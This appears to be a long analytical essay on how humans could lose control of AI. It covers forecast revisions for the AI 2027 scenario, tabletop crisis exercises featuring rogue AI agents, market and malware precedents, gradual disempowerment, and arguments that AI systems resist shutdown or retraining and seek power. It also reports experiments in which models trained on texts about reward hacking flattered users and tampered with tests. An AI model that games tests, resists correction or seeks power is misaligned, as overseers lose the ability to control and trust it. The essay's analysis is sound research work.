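The authors' later revisions mostly concern dates. Even the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When the authors published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, newspapers reported that they now expected the catastrophe years later. The authors replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. Some reporters had compared the old forecast's single most likely year with the new forecast's median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

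In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to 75%. They then moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method, which based forecasts on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

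The largest revision came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a company to have AI researchers in 2027 that it would choose over a team of the best humans, unless someone deliberately slows the work. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November, and they discuss why their model was wrong.

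The forecasts have been too fast and then too slow within a year, but neither error is much evidence about the committee, because officials might refuse to trust AI even if it arrived on schedule.

The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, argued that AI would need far more practical skill to bring such a scenario about, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed both comments from a Guardian article in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Murray also said that many people had lengthened their forecasts because AI performed so unevenly, an argument that has become much weaker during 2026. His argument about inertia is stronger, because in the scenario Congress, the cabinet and the armed forces all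 come to depend on one system within months, and no agency holds out for long.

Another critic examined the forecasting code, and the authors conceded that a graph they had circulated did not closely represent what their model typically produced. Part of the story's appeal was that it seemed to be backed by calculation, but the model forecast only when AI would reach certain abilities. The 6–4 vote and the deal between the two systems were not based on any model.

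One partial remedy is to write several scenarios that start from different assumptions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, for instance, begins with a four-way race. A plan that fails in most of these scenarios probably has a real weakness, whichever scenario is most accurate.

### Officials in an invented crisis

A crisis exercise puts real people into an invented crisis. The players bring their own knowledge, habits and plans, which a scenario's author cannot make up, so the organisers can see what the players don't know.

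*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former principals in the US government, ten were current or former staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the twelve players in the third group were junior analysts, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of people from government.

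The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

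In the first half, the players could not settle who had attacked them, and almost everything else depended on that. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while asking it to open its data centres. Some steps made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

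The players also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but did not know which machines those were, or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own most of the systems, and some come from abroad. The players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's existing broad sectors as their list of infrastructure to protect. Their ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous devices, but others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

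These gaps are real even though the attack was invented. If experienced officials do not know whom to call to switch off a fleet of robots, they will not know in a real crisis either. The exercise is much weaker evidence of how such a crisis would unfold. RAND wrote both halves in advance, so the players' decisions in the first could not change the second. Each run lasted two hours, and everyone played an official, so no company could refuse a request and no AI could react to a move. At least one other exercise has included an AI player. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a player's account of a game based on *AI 2027*, in which he played a rogue AI opposite someone playing the US President.

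In the second half, the organisers also told the players who was to blame. Real officials might wait months for that answer or never get it. The exercise begins with 26 deaths, so it cannot test whether a government would notice a loss of control that did no visible harm. To test that, the organisers would have to give the players two hours of good news. The committee in *AI 2027* never gets an alarm like those deaths.

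RAND Europe has since run exercises with more government officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise the institute ran at a technology symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Attendees played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab. Later developments included signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and hints that China might have built an AI as capable as people in every area. The teams struggled over how to verify the intelligence,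 what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case.

The institute held another exercise in June, again about a fast-moving loss of control at a frontier lab. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the two exercises were meant to test a suspicion that policymakers knew far less about the subject than the labs did, and that both confirmed it. An exercise can show such a gap in knowledge fairly well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) goes further, concluding from the exercises that real monitoring lags well behind what AI models can do. That may be true, but someone would have to examine the monitoring to establish it, because an invented incident cannot.

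### When stories change what people and models do

A story can affect the world without being good evidence about it. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, just after it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the President thought.

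In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them. Members of Congress disliked having a spy agency oversee civilian systems, and in 1987 they gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of setting standards for most of those systems. A House committee also cited the film in 1984 while working on the first federal law against computer crime.

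This was a good way to use fiction, because Reagan asked whether the story was possible and Vessey checked. The story also drew on a real weakness, since the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been warning about such break-ins since the 1960s. But the directive dealt with outsiders getting into computers, which is how the film's plot starts, and not with the decision to let a computer replace the officers who launch missiles.

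According to Antena 3, US Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview about the AI race with China. The people who wrote the scenario want governments to slow that race, but a reader could just as easily conclude from it that America must not fall two months behind.

AI models are also trained on novels, film summaries and essays about AI risk, many of which describe machines that deceive their makers. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from these texts how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training fairly small models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. The later training that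 turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers further trained existing models on invented documents about whether Anthropic's model Claude tends towards reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The documents discussed reward hacking but gave no examples of how to do it. Models trained on documents claiming that Claude does this became more likely to flatter users, and occasionally tampered with the tests for their own code. Further standard training removed the worst of this behaviour.

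The experiments make it credible that writing about AI influences how models behave, at least somewhat. They also suggest that developers could counter this influence by adding better examples, without having to keep all gloomy fiction away from their models. Neither experiment separated fiction from other writing about AI, so the effect of stories about Skynet in particular is still a guess.

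## How could control be lost if no machine rebels?

Passive loss of control, where no system works against people, has already happened with ordinary software on stock exchanges and home computers. Investigators could examine the records afterwards, so accounts of these events are far more reliable than any hypothetical scenario. Several researchers argue that AI could cause similar failures across a whole economy, where they would be much harder to reverse.

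### The selling program and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what is now known as the Flash Crash, American share indices that were already down on the day fell another 5–6% within minutes and then bounced back. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American trading in futures and shares. Economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

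At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund was selling to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. It sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

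The 9% rule assumes that a busy market has plenty of buyers, so a seller who makes up a small part of it should not move the price much. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, which use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much at any time. Once they had bought more than they wanted, they sold, often to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, which left the firms with more contracts to resell. In one 14-second stretch, the firms traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

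The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to follow. According to a letter from the futures exchange, published by the SEC, the E-mini lost 12.75 points, a little over 1% of its value, in about half a second when several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. Almost half of that drop took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are instructions investors leave in advance to sell if the price falls to a certain level.

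At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling under the same rule until about 2:51, but buyers had come back.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, believes that its automatic pause helped the recovery, and points out that share prices kept falling steeply because the stock market had no such pause. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim. In the stock market, many firms had sensibly switched off their own programs when prices stopped making sense, which left almost no buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

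CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the crash had "no one culprit". But in 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel to move the E-mini's price, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Researchers disagree about how much his orders mattered, but nobody has suggested that he wanted a crash or could have stopped one.

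### One owner and a repair that made things worse

A system can get out of control even when it has a single owner, which the market in 2010 did not. Knight Capital, a New Jersey firm that handled about a tenth of all American share trading, owned every machine involved in its disaster on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events almost minute by minute.

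Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so when the eighth server received an order meant for the new code, it ran the old code instead. In 2005, Knight had also moved the part of the old code that counted the shares already traded. Without the count, the old code kept sending orders.

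Over 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges, which led to more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost over $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

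The staff had plenty of information. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not set them up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Heavy trading also made the screen's figures late and inaccurate.

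The engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. The fault was that one server had missed the new code, but they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change is usually a good first step when a system breaks, but here it made those seven servers run the old code too.

Knight could have disconnected the router at any time. But it had no procedure for when to do so, and anyone who did so on their own judgement would have cut off a system that carried around 1% of all American share trading. In Chin and colleagues' terms, Knight had a working way to intervene, but it couldn't properly sense what was happening and nobody was ready to decide.

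### A network that outlived its makers

Conficker was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, mostly without their owners' knowledge. Every day, each infected computer checked a new list of internet addresses for instructions. Conficker's makers could command the whole network by registering one of those addresses and putting instructions there.

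Security researchers worked out the lists and began registering the addresses first. Registering 500 a day would have cost them thousands of dollars daily for as long as the worm lasted, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), so they formed a working group with the companies that sell addresses. A later version of the worm produced 50,000 addresses a day, spread across more than a hundred national and other domains. Nobody had authority over all of these, so the group had to persuade the registries that run national domains one by one. According to SecurityWeek, these registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, and local laws sometimes made it difficult for them to block an address.

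The group mostly succeeded. Chapman (2011) reported in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* that nearly everyone interviewed for the group's own review agreed it had kept the worm's makers from using the network. Its biggest failure was that it could not clean the infected computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that six years after the defenders took over the addresses, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the attackers had given up on the worm. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had made no visible difference.

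Conficker is an imperfect precedent for passive loss, because criminals wrote it and it hid from the computers' owners. It became passive only after defenders cut its makers off from it. It was then a very large network that received no commands and did little harm by itself, which is close to the case that Stix and colleagues' scale leaves out. No person or government could have wiped all the infected computers. Each owner could have wiped their own, but had no reason to spend an afternoon on it if the computer seemed to work fine.

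### Obedient parts, fast reactions and nobody in charge

In the Flash Crash, the programs did what their owners had set them to do. A test of the fund's program on its own would have shown it selling 9% of the trading volume, as intended. The fault appeared only when that program interacted with the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that developers today also build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

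Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but get in each other's way. Two self-driving cars that learned different countries' traffic rules might block an ambulance while both trying to make room for it. In conflict, agents have different goals and do damage as they compete. In collusion, they cooperate when people needed them to compete, as when several shops' pricing agents all keep prices high. The Flash Crash is closer to destabilising dynamics, one of seven conditions that Hammond and colleagues say make failures more likely, than to any of these three types of failure. Experiments with groups of AI agents have since produced some of these failures on a small scale.

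Speed prevents people from understanding events as well as from reacting to them. The Flash Crash took less than half an hour, and two federal agencies needed almost five months to explain it. People at Knight had 45 minutes, which was too short to find out what was wrong, and they did more damage by acting than they would have by waiting.

Each case had a different gap in responsibility for the whole system. In 2010, responsibility was divided among many firms, several exchanges and two regulators. In Conficker's case, nobody had it until volunteers took it on. Knight was responsible for its own system but had not assigned anyone on its staff to halt the router.

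Stopping also had drawbacks each time, often for people other than those it would help. Trading firms that left the market in 2010 protected themselves but made the crash worse for everyone else. A company that runs AI agents could face the same choice if it saw them taking part in something harmful but could not tell how much they were contributing.

### What circuit breakers can and cannot do

Exchanges and regulators added safeguards after these events, which is a good reason not to treat the events as a forecast. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, stock exchanges began to pause trading automatically in any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that brokers must have controls to stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange. A CFTC list of possible safeguards for automated trading includes trading pauses, maximum order sizes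 and limits on how many messages a firm can send. Gruetzemacher wants companies and governments to install similar automatic circuit breakers for AI before an emergency. Gruetzemacher argues that they are cheap and politically easy to introduce now, because they are meant to reset quickly and do not require anyone to agree on how dangerous AI is.

Knight is the best evidence against relying on such rules, because the SEC's rule was already in force. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate of compliance five months earlier. The firm's reviews had confirmed that its existing controls worked but had not covered a router malfunction. In 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after an exercise, and it had fixed only that problem. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

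A badly designed circuit breaker can also cause the panic it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began closing for the day whenever a main index fell by 7%. They closed twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, apparently because investors were rushing to sell before the exchanges shut. The regulator dropped the rule that week.

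Exchanges also have advantages that a wider network of agents would lack. Every E-mini trade passes through one company's computers, which can detect an abnormal price, and a five-second pause in trading harms nobody. The agents of hospitals, power companies and cloud providers don't all pass through a single place, and there is no obvious equivalent of the price to monitor.

Local safeguards could even spread a failure. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a late-2025 article that the security expert Bruce Schneier republished on his website, describes a fictional disaster that kills hundreds of people. It begins in July 2028 with a minor bug at a large internet company. The company's customers have agents that automatically rent computers from other cloud providers, whose own agents mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and restrict traffic. Companies switch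 to their own computers, electricity use jumps, and the power utilities' agents begin rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars lose their connections and pull over, and ambulances get stuck behind them. Meanwhile, millions of small investors' agents try to profit from the turmoil.

The chain has many steps, so this particular disaster is unlikely. But most of the agents in it are protecting something, as the trading firms were when they left the market in 2010. The cloud provider's response would have been right if there had been an attack.

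The article argues that governments are not preparing for this. Organisations will pay to defend themselves against attacks and against their own agents, so consultants write about those dangers, but no company has much reason to pay to prevent a failure of the whole system. The article reports hardly any public discussion of what governments should do. Among other things, it suggests that they fund research into realistic cascades, get developers to test how different companies' models behave together, and support a universal system of IDs for agents. An ID system would not have slowed the Flash Crash, but it would have helped the investigators, who spent much of their time working out who had traded what. Public discussion has begun since the article appeared. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation held a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, and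 the foundation's *New Memo* concludes that current governance is not equipped for risks that arise between agents.

### When the figures improve and the world does not

The Flash Crash and Knight's disaster ended quickly partly because the losses were obvious. Control could also be lost slowly, with no obvious harm for years, and the best-known accounts of this describe societies that seem to be doing well. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A police force can count reported crimes far more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented. An investor can see their wealth on paper but may not know how much control it gives them over anything real.

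Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argues that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, because it works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well. A city might therefore give its police an AI system to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first it would do this by preventing crime. As it improved, it would find easier methods, such as discouraging complaints or hiding the police's failures, which would be reward hacking by an institution instead of a single model.

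People would notice some of this and correct the measures. Christiano's argument depends on people finding these corrections too hard to make themselves as the systems become more complex, and automating that job as well. The automated corrector would then need a measure of its own. There may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong. Many would have a vague sense of it, but they would also be getting richer, and experts would argue in good faith about whether AI systems were any worse than corporate lobbyists.

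Misleading measures are an old problem for institutions. Schools teach to the test and factories have met quotas with useless goods, and people found out because they could compare the figures with their own experience. A city that wants to check its police can still ask residents whether anyone has robbed them. Christiano would reply that such checks work only while the people checking can keep up with whatever is producing the figures. That is a reasonable worry about any one institution, but the argument gives much less reason to think that checking would fail in every institution at about the same time. A society whose courts or press still worked could repair its police.

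The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well until people can no longer recover from a failure. That is active loss of control, though Christiano doesn't expect a clear line between a system that pursues a bad measure and one that has stopped pursuing it. One of his endings has no visible catastrophe. Military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored, and their attempts to respond are ignored too.

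### Competition with nobody to blame

The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts less weight on any one system's goals. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) compares some social processes to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one friend wanders off, the group carries on and the friend catches up, and it matters little who is in front. Critch thinks competition between automated companies could work the same way, so shutting down or correcting one company would change very little.

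In Critch's story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, then let it manage the staff directly. Firms that automate less fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than companies run by people. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their workers retire on generous terms, and goods become very cheap.

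Everyone who might intervene has a reason not to, or no means of doing so. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Courts find no harm, because competition law judges companies by their effect on consumers, who are doing very well. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones, so they relax their own. By the time governments consider shutting the network down, doing so would mean fighting both the companies and the many people who depend on it. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and clean water.

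Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate themselves to keep up. All the versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever hands over more control to AI. The story therefore depends on competition being so strong that no large group of firms or countries can hold back. Whether they can hold back varies a great deal between industries. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely but do not skip safety checks, because regulators ground those that do.

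Customers and owners can also withdraw their money from a harmful company, which works when they bear the harm themselves. Knight's trading stopped that morning because the losses were its own. A production-web company makes its owners and customers richer while damaging everybody's water supply. One person who stops buying from it gives up cheap goods and changes almost nothing.

Competition only partly explains the loss of control in Critch's story. A fully automated company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could trade just as fast as its rivals, so competition would not drive it out. Its shareholders also need farmland and water, and could tell it to protect them. In Critch's story this doesn't happen because the software's real aims are opaque, left over from training that rewarded productive business practices. Besides competition, losing control requires either that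 most companies have somewhat misaligned software, or that shareholders would each like to save the water but can't agree on who should pay.

Christiano has argued that waiting for proof of harm could be fatal. In a podcast interview with AXRP (2021), he compared delegating work to AI systems to hiring 100 billion employees. People could not easily undo this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose undoing it. But the loss of control would then no longer be passive, since the systems would be resisting.

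Critch also describes a "flash war", in which two rival countries each set up systems that automatically detect attacks and retaliate. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In a second version, the detectors alert people instead of triggering the weapons directly, but those people have public orders to retaliate whenever their screens show an attack, and the result is the same. Petrov worked in a system much like this in 1983, but the outcome was different because he did not treat its output as proof of an attack.

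### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and shop, but mostly because these systems can't run without them. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. Consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it, so companies mostly make things that people want. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

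If AI did most of the work, citizens could lose influence over their government while keeping the vote. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose little by ignoring its citizens, and automated police would not refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, whose rulers can often do without their people's consent. The economy and public services might improve at the same time, which would make the loss of influence hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, food or energy because machines use these resources more profitably.

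The argument assumes that AI will replace people in nearly every important role and that states serve people mainly because they need them. The first assumption depends on how far AI will go, but the second is open to doubt even now. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else, because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count because human officials, judges and police make them count, and that AI would replace these people too. If so, the important question is who staffs the courts and the security forces, and a country could decide to keep people in those jobs even if it automated everything else.

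The paper also considers whether the state could rescue people from an economy that had stopped needing them, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue, so they would have even less power over it than before. The paper gives a similar reply to the idea that people would notice and stop the process. Companies that profit from AI can spend money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which weakens the institutions that people would use to resist.

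Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society that lets disaster happen without resisting. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that a technology may open a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Nearly every feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes matters worse, but historically, new technologies have also provoked opposition that slowed or redirected them. People also react to what they expect, and customers who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause great social upheaval before such AI exists.

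Jedlička is right that the argument mostly leaves out strikes, protest parties and angry elections. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, special taxes and social norms against AI, but they regard these mainly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't. So the disagreement is mostly about whether opposition could succeed in many countries at once. Neither side has measured this, and Jedlička's historical examples show that people can resist a technology but not that they usually win. Opposition such as a general strike would also make the loss of control harder for a government to overlook.

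A last objection to all three accounts is that people can depend completely on a system and still control it, as they do with piped water and electricity. Dependence does take away one form of control, since a city can't turn off its water for a month. But the city can still test the water, repair the pipes and dismiss the managers. Similarly, a government still controls an AI network it depends on if officials can find out what the network is doing without relying on its own reports, change its instructions and move its work to another supplier. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how large a part they play in legal processes and policymaking. Those figures would show how much decision-making people had handed over. To learn whether they could take it back, a government would have to try it now and then, for instance by running a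 benefits office without AI agents for a week.

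## Why might an AI system resist control?

An AI agent might resist being switched off even if nobody built it to want to survive, because it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes one of its co-authors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a machine built only to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stay on. In the novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, by contrast, scientists had to build in the desire to survive. Resistance of this kind would be an active loss of control, and a government whose agents resisted could not even practise running a benefits office without them.

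In this debate, words such as "goal", "want" and "prefer" describe how a system chooses between actions and do not imply that it feels anything.

### From a harmless goal to a reason to resist

Most of the argument comes from two papers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Put together, the argument has five premises:

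1. An AI system has a goal that lies in the future, and it chooses the actions that it expects to advance that goal.
2. Intelligence does not by itself give the system a humane goal.
3. Some things, such as staying in operation, help with almost any goal.
4. A capable system will recognise this and pursue those things.
5. People can get in the way, because they can switch the system off, change its goal or use resources that it could use.

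It follows that a capable system will sometimes resist people, even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He sees no reason why a system with a great deal of this skill could not use it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis is only about which goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

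For the third premise, Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. They are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal might not limit how far a machine pursues them. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would carry on if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside for it.

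Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself, keeping its goals is a more basic aim than survival. If developers retrain a sand-counting machine to count shells, less sand gets counted, so the machine's present goal gives it a reason to avoid retraining. Yet retraining is one of the main ways developers correct a model. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes that the machine has such a reason. It argues that a machine that accepts retraining never acts irrationally, because it pursues its goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards. That may be right about rationality, but it is less useful for predicting behaviour. A machine that ranks its options by how much sand will get counted will rank retraining low, even if accepting it would not be irrational.

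The fourth premise is the weakest. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives a similar example in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he does not try to become one because he values his time more and would probably fail.

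Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an AI system reach its goal, that the system will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks that arguments for human extinction need the third claim and usually support only the first. His main target is a longer argument by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has also assigned a probability to its conclusion. But a government can lose control of a network without humanity being disempowered, for example if an agent evades a single shutdown to finish the job it was given.

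Bostrom stresses that whether the fifth premise holds depends on the situation. A machine that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it could later produce more by getting rid of people, it would stop cooperating at once, and its owners could have learned little about this from its years of good service.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

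*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supports this argument with mathematics that doesn't assume machines are ambitious. It addresses a long-standing complaint from critics that people who made the argument were projecting human ambition onto machines.

They used a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent in a world. The world is always in one of a fixed number of states. The agent picks an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

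A hypothetical robot is at a junction with two doors. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with two rooms, and the robot can stay in either of them for good. If the robot is patient enough, only where it ends up matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six orders, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown would be the best choice in only one of every hundred orders.

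"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Turner and colleagues, proves that reward functions tend to favour keeping more options open. Suppose one part of the world offers a copy of every option in another part, and perhaps more. If we take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour heading for the larger part as favour the smaller, which is the sense of "tend to" in the title. In Pac-Man, for instance, a ghost that catches the player ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

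They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

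The theorems hold for an agent that knows the whole state of a finite world and always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues caution that agents in real tasks lack some of this information and that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

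### Do most goals tell us anything about real ones?

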